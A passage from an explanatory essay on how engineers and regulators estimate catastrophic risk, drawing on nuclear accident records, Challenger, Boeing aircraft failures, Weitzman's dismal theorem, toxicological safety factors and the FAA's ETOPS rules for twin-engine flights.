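
For the EPR, *λT* is about 0.011, which is the number of accidents expected over that period if the reactors were as safe as Areva claimed. For eight accidents, the formula gives about 5 in 10^24.

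Other researchers count fewer accidents. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) does not class three of Raju's eight as full core damage. At Greifswald in East Germany, a few fuel elements overheated but did not melt. At Saint-Laurent in France, one accident melted 50 kilograms of more than 100 tonnes of fuel, and the other melted one channel out of more than a thousand. That leaves Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) counts Fukushima as one accident, because one earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns, but adds a 1967 accident in Scotland that Raju left out. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (Ha-Duong and Journé, 2014) notes that no authoritative public list exists and that the definition of an accident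 is fuzzy.

| Count | Core-damage accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 reactor-years |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 2,500 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | about 15,000 | 3,000 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 3,700 |

Raju argues that Fukushima should count as three accidents because each of its reactors also adds to the total of reactor-years. This is right for an average rate, but the three meltdowns were not independent, and a formula that treats them as independent gives more certainty than the record supports. If Fukushima counts as one accident, Raju's probability for the EPR rises about 500,000-fold, to 3 in 10^18, which is still negligible.

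At the rate estimated in 1975, about 0.75 accidents would be expected in that much operation, and all four counts are higher. Even for the most lenient count, Rose and Sweeting's 95 percent interval runs from one in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548, which excludes the 1975 estimate of one in 20,000. However, the 1975 study covered only American water-cooled reactors, which account for almost all of the American record of 3,731 reactor-years and one core melt by the end of 2011. If the true rate was one in 20,000, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 17 percent. On the American record alone, the estimate may have been too low, but it could also have been right.

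Precursors give a more sensitive test. Analysts estimate the probability that each recorded event would have led to core damage, add up these probabilities and divide by the reactor-years. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) cites an NRC estimate made this way for 1969 to 1979 of 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor-year, 46 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. The NRC estimate is probably somewhat too high, because it counted Three Mile Island as a certain meltdown although the valve might have closed.

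### Whether reactors became safer

The precursor estimate for American reactors falls by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island, a drop that Wheatley and colleagues attribute to the modifications and training that followed. Their estimate for recent decades is below one in 10,000 and close to what plants' own risk analyses give. This evidence suggests that the calculations of the 1970s were much too low for the reactors of the time and that today's are roughly right. But the precursor estimates are not independent of the plants' analyses, because analysts score precursors with the same kind of risk model. Between 2000 and 2010, 30 percent of the significant American precursors were sequences that the NRC's models did not include.

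Rose and Sweeting looked for evidence of learning in the record of smaller accidents and incidents. In one list of 99 events, the rate fell from about 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 per 1,000 in 2010. In a shorter list of 16, the rate started high, but they saw no clear trend after that. Reporting may also have changed. The United States has more than three times as many listed events as expected from its reactor-years, and Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American reactors had more incidents or American journalists and regulators recorded more of them.

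If reactors have become safer, pooling old and new ones overstates the risk of the new ones. Raju therefore repeated his calculation with an accident rate that falls exponentially as the industry gains experience. With Fukushima counted as one accident, the probability that Areva's figure is right rises to about 1 in 100 billion. He concluded that assuming progress cannot justify the vendors' figures.

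That conclusion seems too strong. Raju's model allows safety to have improved by at most a factor of 50 since the first commercial reactors, whereas Areva's figure is about 700 times lower than the historical average. The model therefore nearly rules out the claimed improvement before any data are included. It also assumes steady progress across the whole industry, so it cannot represent one new design that is much safer than everything before it. Old accidents show that plants of earlier types never had rates anywhere near one in a million, and that an industry can wrongly believe its plants have such rates. Neither those accidents nor a few dozen reactor-years of EPR operation could show whether the EPR has such a rate.

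Raju notes that suppliers refused to build reactors in India unless the law protected them from liability, even though Indian law capped compensation for a nuclear accident at about 25 billion rupees. If the chance of an accident was one in 10 million per year, insuring the whole amount should have cost about 2,500 rupees a year, then around $40. The suppliers may not have believed their own figures, though a company could also fear that a future government would ignore the cap.

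The 1975 study was less accurate about the size of accidents. The most expensive accident in it would have caused $14 billion of property damage, around $64 billion in 2017 money, and had an estimated probability of one in a billion per reactor-year. Wheatley and colleagues put the public economic cost of Fukushima at $50 billion to $100 billion and that of Chernobyl at $150 billion to $250 billion. Fukushima involved three reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the study did not cover, but two accidents of this size in 15,000 reactor-years are hard to reconcile with a probability of one in a billion. No accident has exceeded the study's worst case for immediate deaths, which was 3,300. Chernobyl killed about thirty people in its first months.

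### What the analysts left out

Fukushima shows how a calculation can be wrong by many orders of magnitude even when the figures for individual parts are sensible. The site had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju calculates that if each had a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that 12 would fail in the same year was about one in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. The Reactor Safety Study had judged the risk from tidal waves negligible for American plants because coastal plants were required to withstand the largest waves that could be expected.

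Early risk estimates can be too high or too low overall, because analysts leave out ways to recover as well as ways to fail. When the NRC repeated the exercise for five plants in 1990, it had learned of failures that were less well recognised in 1975, such as leaking seals on the coolant pumps, and had also found new ways to stop an accident before the core was damaged. It advised caution about any core-damage figure below one in 100,000, because events outside the analysis could matter more at that level.

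Boeing made the same kind of mistake with the 787. During certification, it estimated that the aircraft's lithium-ion batteries would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked 787 in Boston, and nine days later another began to smoke in flight over Japan. Raju notes that the fleet had flown only 52,000 hours by then. At the predicted rate, the chance of two such events in that time was about one in 74,000. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its 2014 report on the Boston fire that a short circuit inside one cell had overheated its neighbours. Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of such a short circuit. Regulators grounded the fleet until Boeing had enclosed the batteries in steel boxes that vent smoke outside the aircraft. This remedy works even if cells fail more often than predicted.

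Boeing wrongly assumed that if software on the 737 MAX pushed the nose down by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and follow an existing procedure. The software was meant to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. According to a 2019 NTSB report, Boeing tested its assumption in a simulator by reproducing the unwanted nose-down movement. It did not reproduce the sensor failure that would cause the movement, which also set off several other alarms. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Between the two crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a correction the fault might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing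 worked on new software.

### Challenger

Bartel writes that NASA tried fault trees in the 1960s but moved away from them because the resulting numbers were so uncertain, at about the time the nuclear industry was adopting them. When the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the agency had no agreed estimate of the risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, described the disagreement in an appendix to its report. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 flights, and managers put it at one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

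*Challenger* was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. The chance of a loss by then was 22 percent by the engineers' estimate and about one in 4,000 by the managers'. In the end, two shuttles were lost in 135 flights, or about one in 68. Engineers inside the same organisation had therefore made a good estimate before the accident, and part of the failure was in deciding whose estimate to use.

The Challenger accident began at a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters, where rubber O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping. The designers had expected no damage to these rings, but after the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. Erosion occurred again on later flights. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how engineers at NASA and its contractor investigated the damage each time, found reasons to think that the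 joint would still seal, and recorded the risk as acceptable in a formal review. The next flight came back safely, and the accepted amount of damage became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the people involved were mostly following the rules, which makes this process harder to prevent than misconduct.

Feynman objected to the logic of these reviews. On one flight a ring had eroded by a third of its radius. Officials cited a safety factor of three because tests suggested that the ring would fail only after eroding by a full radius. But a safety factor is a margin for loads beyond those expected, and the ring was not supposed to erode at all. Feynman thought the erosion showed that engineers did not understand the joint and therefore could not know that erosion on the next flight would stop at a third.

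On the night before Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, the contractor's engineers argued that the cold would stiffen the O-rings in the booster joints. The participants looked only at earlier flights with damage and saw no clear link with temperature, since damage had occurred on both warm and cool days. The presidential commission later included the undamaged flights and their temperatures, which showed a link. All four flights with joints below 65 degrees Fahrenheit had damaged rings, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones.

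### Two ways to read a near miss

The rate of catastrophes is the rate of dangerous events multiplied by the chance that one of them ends in catastrophe. A near miss is evidence about both factors. It suggests that dangerous events are more common than people thought, and that the remaining defences sometimes hold. Whether a near miss alarms or reassures a regulator depends on which factor the regulator focuses on.

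In 1975, as the Reactor Safety Study neared completion, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to a seal while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for seven hours and disabled safety systems on two reactors, but neither core melted. From this event, Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt from such fires at about one in 100,000 reactor-years. Because this was only a fifth of the risk from all other causes, the team stood by its earlier judgment about fires but conceded that one fire might not be typical. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires mattered so little, but they also cited Browns Ferry as a case where operators saved a plant in ways the study had ignored. Wheatley and colleagues call the fire an alarming precursor. The industry spent billions of dollars on changes after the fire.

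The weight each reading deserves depends on what people believed beforehand. If they expected a cable fire of this size once in 10,000 reactor-years, and one happens within the first few hundred, they should greatly raise their estimate of how often such fires occur. One successful recovery is much weaker evidence about how often the defences fail, because even a defence that fails half the time has an even chance of holding once. A near miss that surprised the analysts should therefore usually raise the estimated risk, while one that they had predicted, and that occurred at about the expected rate, can lower it if the defences worked as designed.

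The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima each had a forerunner. In 1977, a relief valve of the kind that failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 1975, a reactor of the Chernobyl type near Leningrad damaged its fuel and released radiation. In 1999, a storm partly flooded the Blayais site in France and cut off some of its power, and French plants improved their flood protection afterwards. Official severity ratings can understate the seriousness of such events. On the international scale, which runs from 0 to 7, an event stopped only by luck can score no higher than 3. Wheatley and colleagues calculate that an event with a 10 percent chance of becoming a level 7 accident should be rated 6, because each level represents about ten times the harm of the level below.

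### Which estimates are remembered

Investigators check risk estimates only for equipment that has failed, so a collection of famous accidents will make past estimates look worse than they were. The size of this selection effect can sometimes be calculated. Suppose Boeing had correctly estimated the chance of each of a thousand different failures at one in 10 million per flight hour. The chance that any of those failures would happen twice in 52,000 flight hours is still only about 1.3 percent. Selection is therefore a poor explanation for the 787 battery failures. It is a much better one for Three Mile Island, since an event with a one-in-six chance needs little explanation.

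Overestimates of risk are also harder to detect. In the late 1940s a committee led by the physicist Edward Teller wanted an empty zone around every reactor, with a radius in miles equal to one-hundredth of the square root of its power in kilowatts. For a 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, this came to five miles. The committee said this caution was necessary because so little was known. Bartel quotes a veteran of the Atomic Energy Commission who later called the rule "very conservative" and, for reactors then operating, "very unrealistic". The rule soon proved unworkable even at Hanford, where the zones extended beyond the site. If everyone had obeyed the rule, no accident could have shown how much of the distance was unnecessary.

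A high risk estimate can also prompt precautions that prevent the predicted accident. The Reactor Safety Study found that two valves in one reactor design could both fail, with the first failure going unnoticed, and that testing them monthly would make the resulting accident about twenty times less likely. If plants then test the valves and the accident never happens, the original estimate may still have been right.

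A fair comparison has to include every system of a kind, whether or not it failed, as the reactor counts do. Those counts suggest that early risk calculations were too low by a factor of between five and ten for the world's reactors, and perhaps by more for American reactors in the 1970s, but they come from a single industry and a handful of accidents. There is broader evidence that experts give uncertainty ranges that are too narrow. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared a century of published measurements of the speed of light and other physical constants with the values accepted later. The later values fell outside the physicists' stated error bars much more often than they should have. The physicists were not trying to license a plant or defend a launch, and their errors went in both directions.

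## When wide uncertainty justifies a stricter limit

If early uncertainty bands tend to be too narrow, as the nuclear record and the physicists' error bars suggest, a regulator should widen them. Whether a system then fails its limit depends on which number the regulator compares with the limit. Widening the band leaves the median unchanged, usually raises the mean, and can move an upper percentile in either direction.

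### Mean and median

Engineers are often unsure of a failure rate by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. For example, they may think the true rate is as likely to be ten times higher than their estimate as ten times lower. They usually represent this uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a normal distribution. The true rate is equally likely to be above or below the median of this distribution.

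Errors in the two directions are equally likely but not equally large. If the median is one in a million, a rate ten times higher is nine in a million above it, while a rate ten times lower is only 0.9 in a million below. The mean is therefore higher than the median:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the rate. The 95th percentile is exp(1.645σ) times the median, so the median and 95th percentile together determine the mean.

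| 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median | Mean, as a multiple of the median | Share of the mean that comes from rates above the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 16% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 30 | 8.5 | 66% |
| 100 | 50 | 88% |

Suppose the median is one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the regulator requires a mean below one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵). If the 95th percentile is 30 times the median, the mean is 8.5 in a million and the system passes. If the 95th percentile is 100 times the median, the mean is 50 in a million and the system fails, even though the limit and the median are the same.

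The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty factor of five in either direction. If that estimate was a median and the factor of five marked the 95th percentile, the mean was about one in 12,000. Widening the factor to 30 would have raised the mean to about one in 2,400, which is within the range of the later worldwide counts. This agreement proves little, because the reviewers who called the uncertainty band too narrow could not say how wide it should have been. But the example shows that a study can have a reasonable central estimate and still seriously underestimate the risk.

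A limit on the mean is simple to justify because the mean equals the probability of failure on the next use. *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (Strigini and Wright, 2014) reports that the NRC's guidance specifies the mean for most regulatory applications. It also notes that a requirement such as "no more than one failure in 100,000 demands" is often ambiguous, because it could apply to the mean or require a stated confidence that the true rate is below the limit.

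### Upper percentiles

Under the second reading, the rule limits an upper percentile. If the regulator requires the 95th percentile to be below one in 100,000, a system with a median of one in a million fails if its 95th percentile is more than ten times the median. The mean rule would allow a factor of up to about 34, so the percentile rule is stricter for bands of ordinary width.

When the uncertainty band is very wide, a limit on the 95th percentile is more lenient than a limit on the mean, because the mean exceeds the 95th percentile once that percentile is more than about 220 times the median. The designers of the new chemical plant in the earlier example were 99 percent sure of a rate of one release in a million years, and otherwise expected one in a hundred years. Their 95th percentile is therefore one in a million years, but their mean is about one in 10,000. The plant would pass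 a percentile rule, which ignores the 1 percent chance that accounts for nearly all of its risk. The same problem arises with climate change. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, writes that climate scientists call an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its probability is below 5 percent, and attributes around half or more of the expected loss of welfare to such outcomes.

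Under a percentile rule, an applicant whose system narrowly fails could sometimes pass by claiming to know less about it. This is because, as a lognormal distribution widens around a fixed mean, its 95th percentile rises to 3.9 times the mean and then falls. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* makes the related point that the meaning of "conservative" in a Bayesian assessment depends on whether the assessor reports an expected failure rate or a confidence bound.

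### When more uncertainty means fewer accidents

Greater uncertainty about a system's failure rate raises the risk of the next use only if it raises the mean rate. Suppose one system fails on exactly 1 percent of trials. Another has a 10 percent chance of being a bad system that fails on 10 percent of trials, and a 90 percent chance of never failing. Both have a 1 percent chance of failing on the next trial. Over 100 trials, the first system has a 37 percent chance of no failures (0.99^100), while the second has a 90 percent chance.

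If both systems kept running after each failure, each would have an expected one failure per 100 trials. But the uncertain system fails only in the one case in ten where it is bad, and in that case it would fail about ten times. Stopping it after the first failure would prevent the other nine.

Strigini and Wright proved that this holds generally. If the mean failure probability per demand is *q*, the chance of surviving *t* demands is at least (1 − *q*)^*t* and at most 1 − *q*. The chance equals the lower bound when the failure probability is known exactly, and the upper bound when the system either always fails or never does. A system with a worse mean can therefore be more likely to survive. A system with a known failure probability of one in 10,000 has a 90.5 percent chance of surviving 1,000 demands, while one with a mean of one in 100 but an extremely broad distribution can have a chance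 of nearly 99 percent.

If a developer and a regulator agree on a mean rate, and the regulator then insists on a wider interval around it to be cautious, the forecast of long-run survival becomes more optimistic. When only one rate is uncertain, an assessor who wants to be pessimistic should treat the mean as if it were known exactly, although this can exaggerate the risk by orders of magnitude and lead the regulator to reject a safe system. When several components are uncertain, treating their means as exact is not always pessimistic.

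Testing also helps more when the uncertainty is wide. After 50 clean trials, the chance that the second system is the bad kind falls from one in ten to about one in 1,700. The same number of trials on the first system adds no information, because its rate was already known. A period of restricted use may therefore suit an uncertain system better than a lower tolerance.

Strigini and Wright suggest that regulators dislike a wide band of uncertainty partly because they fear blame. The first Ariane 5 rocket had a design fault that made its loss certain, and they suspect that the criticism would have been milder if investigators had found a fault with a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the rocket. In their experiments, laypeople choosing between games of chance often preferred the more predictable game even when it gave them a lower chance of winning.

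There are also better reasons for a stricter limit when uncertainty is wide. A wide band often means that nobody has good grounds for the mean either, and then the assumption of equal means fails. The advantage of wide uncertainty also depends on stopping after the first failure, which may be impossible if thousands of copies share a fault and cause harm before anyone notices. Aversion to unknown probabilities and the value of keeping options open justify caution even if the mean is no higher.

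### Weitzman's dismal theorem

So far, we have assumed that every failure does the same amount of harm. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that when a hazard's losses have no obvious upper limit, uncertainty about the tail can outweigh everything else in a comparison of costs and benefits. He called this result the dismal theorem.

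His model concerns how much people can consume about two centuries from now, after subtracting the damage from climate change. In the simplest version, the growth of consumption follows a normal curve with a known average but an unknown spread. Economists must estimate the spread from limited observations, and it may be larger than those observations suggest. A forecast that accounts for this uncertainty has to average over many normal curves, some much wider than others. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a normal curve in the middle but has fatter tails.

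With few observations, the distribution has few degrees of freedom and very fat tails. The probability of a value more than four standardized units above the centre is about 0.00003 under a normal curve but 0.014 with three degrees of freedom, more than 400 times as high. At ten units, it is less than one in 10^23 under the normal curve but about one in a thousand with three degrees of freedom. The lower tail, which contains the disasters, has the same shape.

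To value what people would lose, economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to someone who has less. In a common version, a person with a tenth as much values the next unit a hundred times as highly. The value of extra consumption then rises exponentially as growth falls. Under a normal distribution, the probability of such losses falls even faster, so the average value of extra consumption remains finite. Under a Student-t distribution, the probability falls only as a power of the distance from the centre, so the average grows without limit as the calculation includes worse outcomes. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount changes this result. In theory, society should therefore give up almost everything it has to make the future slightly safer.

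Weitzman did not regard that as practical advice. He made the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he derived from the value of avoiding a collapse of civilisation. The minimum is 1 percent of present consumption if that value is 100 times a year's consumption per person, and 0.1 percent if it is 1,000 times. As the assumed value rises, the amount worth paying for safety rises without limit, so the policy depends heavily on a number that nobody knows.

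### Objections and replies

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the economist William Nordhaus criticizes Weitzman's assumption that losses can become infinitely bad. He imagines an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumption, people should pay that sum however small the probability of a collision, even if it is one in 10 followed by a million zeros. Nobody behaves this way, and it is hard to see why anybody should.

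Whether a distribution has a fat tail doesn't settle how strict a policy should be. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for future warming, each giving about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C, and limited how valuable extra consumption can become. If that value stops rising at 5°C of warming, his formulas give an expected value of 10.4 times today's for the thin-tailed distribution and 7.9 times for the fat-tailed one. The thin-tailed distribution then justifies more spending because it makes moderate warming more likely, with a 36 percent chance of at least 2°C against 23 percent. If the value keeps rising until 15°C, the order reverses, with 13 times today's value for the thin-tailed distribution and 17 times for the fat-tailed one.

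Weitzman had expected this kind of objection, and in his reply, *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), he called infinity "a side show". A cap replaces the infinite answer with a large finite one, but that answer depends on where the economist puts the cap. In Pindyck's own figures, moving the cap from 5°C to 15°C more than doubles the fat-tailed result. This is good support for the claim that the analysis is fragile, but weaker support for any particular policy, because a fragile calculation doesn't show how much to spend.

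Nordhaus also doubted that the tail is fat enough. In a simplified version of the theorem, the expected value is infinite only if risk aversion is at least one plus the exponent that describes how quickly disasters become rarer as they become worse. He estimated this exponent at about 3, using falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Risk aversion would then have to be at least 4, while Pindyck puts the usual range at 1.5 to 4. However, most of these falls came from wars and commodity shocks in single countries, which could still trade with others and receive aid, so they are weak evidence about a collapse that affects every country at once.

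Another objection is that the theorem doesn't model any policy. It gives the value of a tiny, certain improvement in the future, and that value can be infinite even when the best total amount to spend is modest. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepted this objection for Weitzman's original model but pointed out that no climate policy can deliver a certain improvement. He extended the theorem to policies that only change the probabilities of different outcomes. If such a policy doesn't thin the tail of the distribution enough, expected welfare can still be unbounded. Under a common assumption about climate damage and one published distribution for warming, expected welfare stays finite only if risk aversion is below 1.5.

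Millner found the objection to unlimited losses convincing, but thought it raised an ethical question about how much society should value avoiding a catastrophe. Asking individuals may not answer that question, because he showed that even if every person places a finite value on catastrophe, some ways of combining their preferences let a very small, extremely risk-averse minority make the social value infinite.

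Pindyck also pointed out that if each of twelve possible catastrophes would justify spending 10 percent of national income when considered alone, dealing with all of them would cost 120 percent. Weitzman had listed several potential catastrophes besides climate change, including pandemics, biotechnology and "runaway rogue computers", and thought each might deserve its own rough estimate. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that no universal rule determines when ordinary cost-benefit analysis applies.

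For most hazards, the dispute matters less than it does for the climate. A chemical plant can release only the gas it contains, so the worst loss is limited and the expected loss is finite. Weitzman thought that the great majority of cost-benefit analyses were of this kind. His argument is strong where nobody can set a convincing upper limit on the damage. In those cases a regulator has good reason to be strict, but cannot use the theorem to determine how strict to be.

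### Safety factors for missing data

Toxicologists routinely have to choose how strict to be, and they use round numbers to do it. To set a safe daily dose, the US Environmental Protection Agency typically starts from the highest dose that caused no harm in animals. It divides this by ten because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. If an important study is missing, such as one on reproduction, the agency can divide again by up to ten. If the highest harmless dose of a pesticide in rats was 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, the safe daily dose for people would be 0.05 milligrams per kilogram with complete data, and 0.005 with the full factor for missing data.

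Congress wrote a similar precaution into the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. When the Environmental Protection Agency sets limits on pesticide residues in food, it must by default apply an extra tenfold margin to protect infants and children, partly because data on their exposure and sensitivity may be incomplete. It may use a different margin only if reliable data show that this would be safe for them.

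The factor of ten began largely as a convention, and its proper size depends on the decision rule. Suppose that a missing study could change the safe dose by a lognormal factor whose 95th percentile is ten. A rule based on the 95th percentile then justifies dividing the dose by ten, but one based on the mean justifies dividing by only 2.7. The mean would justify a factor of ten if the 95th percentile were about 34.

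Toxicologists can test the assumption on chemicals that have complete data. They can leave out one study, set a dose from the rest, and see how much lower the dose would have been with that study included. A factor large enough to cover this difference for 95 percent of chemicals has a clear meaning, even if its size is partly a choice about how cautious to be.

Multiplying safety factors together gives a stricter limit than the individual factors suggest. If three independent uncertainties each have a 95th percentile of ten, the 95th percentile of their combined effect is about 54. Dividing by 1,000, the product of the three tens, would be insufficient for only about one chemical in 450. A regulator may want that much protection for children, but should choose it deliberately.

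Another argument for a large factor is based on incentives more than statistics. A company that could sell just as much pesticide without the missing study has little reason to pay for it, and a tenfold penalty gives it one. This argument works only if the company can produce the evidence at a reasonable cost. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns that some reliability targets will remain too high for anyone to verify in practice. A limit that can be relaxed only after such a target is verified is in effect a permanent ban.

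### What strictness costs

A strict limit delays the benefits of a new system, and the old one may go on causing harm in the meantime. It can also delay the evidence that would justify relaxing the limit, because much of the evidence about a new kind of plant or vehicle comes from using it. Toxicologists largely avoid this problem because they can run the missing study in a laboratory while people are exposed to very little of the pesticide.

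If the regulator allows three of the new chemical plants and they run for a year without a release, the chance that the design is the bad kind, with one release in a hundred years, barely changes. The mean release rate falls by only about 3 percent from one in 10,000. If the regulator had allowed 300 plants, a year without a release would have cut the mean to about six in a million, roughly one-seventeenth of the rate for old plants.

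The larger programme has about a 1 percent chance of at least one release in that year, compared with 0.03 percent for three plants. But 300 old plants doing the same work would have a 3 percent chance. If the new plants replace old ones, the strict regulator avoids little risk and gives up a good chance of finding a much safer design.

If the design is bad, 300 plants would have about three releases in the first year, and several might happen before the regulator could close the other plants. Three plants would take a century to accumulate the same 300 plant-years of experience. If the regulator could stop everything immediately after the first release, a fast programme and a slow one would each have about one release, at different dates. Slow expansion therefore saves lives mainly when it gives the regulator time to react, or when inspections, tests and precursors can reveal the fault before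 a release happens.

The time a regulator needs depends on whether the harm continues after the activity stops. Weitzman accepted that "wait and see" can be a sensible policy for many air pollutants, which disappear soon after emissions end. But he cited calculations showing that if carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, its concentration would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before industrialisation. When harm lasts that long, a regulator cannot rely on relaxing the limit early and correcting any mistake later.

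## Twin-engine aircraft and the distance from an airport

Over several decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let twin-engine airliners fly farther and farther from the nearest airport as evidence about their engines accumulated. The programme is known as ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes. Aviation regulators can often correct a limit they relaxed too early, because they can ground an aircraft type or shorten its routes within days.

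*Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013) traces the restriction to 1953, when American regulators barred airliners with fewer than four engines from flying more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at the speed the aircraft could hold with one engine stopped. In 1952, a piston engine failed about once every 4,000 hours, and an aircraft lost two engines about once in 8 million flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 200 aircraft each flying 2,500 hours a year could expect a double failure every sixteen years. Jet engines proved far more reliable, and in the 1960s regulators released three-engine jets from the rule. They kept it for twins, which mostly lacked the range to cross an ocean anyway. The Boeing 767, which entered service in 1982, had that range.

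### Two hours, then three

When Boeing asked for a longer limit, the head of the FAA, Lynn Helms, replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twin-engine aircraft fly long routes over water. He worried more about what depended on the engines than about the engines themselves. With one engine stopped, an aircraft flies lower, where ice forms, and the other engine has to power the de-icing, hydraulic and electrical systems as well as keep the aircraft in the air. Boeing responded by adding another generator and better fire suppression in the cargo hold. Pilots were also wary because, according to their union, ALPA, the industry had little experience of such flights.

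The FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (June 1985) set out how an airline could get permission to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport. The goal was to match the safety of three- and four-engine aircraft on long routes. An aircraft needed at least three independent sources of electrical power, and its cargo fire suppression had to last for the longest diversion plus fifteen minutes. The manufacturer also needed a record of at least 250,000 engine-hours. This threshold was convenient for Boeing because 767s with Pratt & Whitney engines had already logged 276,920 engine-hours when the FAA drafted it in 1984. Those with General Electric engines had logged 191,400.

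The FAA raised the maximum to 180 minutes in December 1988. As the FAA (2007) later described the system, an aircraft type that had qualified for 120 minutes could apply for 180 after a year of service at that limit. Each airline also had to qualify. It normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft before flying at 120 minutes, and another year at 120 before flying at 180.

In 2007, the agency turned this guidance into regulations and allowed limits beyond 180 minutes. The current requirements, in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, allow at most 0.05 engine shutdowns in flight per 1,000 engine-hours for approval up to 120 minutes, 0.02 for up to 180, and 0.01 beyond that. In 2011, Boeing announced that it would offer the 777 with approval for up to 330 minutes.

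These rates cover the world fleet, meaning every aircraft with the same combination of airframe and engine, whether or not it flies extended routes. A manufacturer can therefore build most of its record on flights that stay close to an airport, where an engine shutdown usually means only an early landing.

Besides showing a low shutdown rate, the manufacturer must list every shutdown in the fleet's history, along with unplanned shutdowns on the ground and cases in which the crew could not get the thrust they wanted. It must find the cause of each event and show that it has an effective correction, such as a redesigned part or a new inspection. Airlines must then adopt these corrections on aircraft they use on extended routes. The rule makes exceptions if nobody can determine the cause, if no correction is technically feasible, or if the fleet already meets the 0.02 rate (0.01 for approval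 beyond 180 minutes). An engine with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can qualify for 120 minutes only with a list of corrections that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

After approval, the FAA continues to monitor the world-fleet rate, averaged over the previous twelve months. If the rate rises above the limit, the agency asks the manufacturers how they will reduce it, and it can order modifications or withdraw the approval. An airline must investigate each of its own shutdowns and, if its rate is high, look for a shared cause in its maintenance or operations.

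The FAA says it will not revoke an airline's permission to fly twins far from an airport for a high engine-shutdown rate alone, because the rate is unreliable for small fleets. Ten twins that each fly ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours in a year, so a single shutdown gives them a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours for the next twelve months. But if the shutdowns have a common cause in the airline's own programme, the FAA can shorten the permitted distance or end the permission.

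### Why counting single shutdowns works

An engine shutdown is a precursor of the loss of both engines far from land. The catastrophe is too rare to count, but at a rate of 0.02, a fleet can expect five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours. A short calculation connects the two. Let *r* be the shutdown rate per engine-hour and *t* the number of hours to the nearest airport. In any hour of flight, the chance that one of the two engines stops is 2*r*. The other must then run for *t* hours, and the chance that it stops on the way is *r* × *t*. If the engines fail independently, the risk of losing both is therefore

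2*r* × *r* × *t* per flight hour

For the piston engines of 1952 and a one-hour limit, this formula gives one double failure in 8 million flight hours, the figure DeSantis reports. The table gives the formula's results for the highest shutdown rate allowed at each later limit.

| Distance limit | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Independent double failures per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes (piston engines, 1952) | 0.25 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
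| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

From the second row to the last, the permitted distance nearly triples while the implied risk falls by a factor of nine. The risk is proportional to the distance and to the square of the shutdown rate, so an aircraft whose engines fail half as often could fly four times as far from an airport at the same risk. The FAA relaxed the distance limit without accepting a higher risk of this kind.

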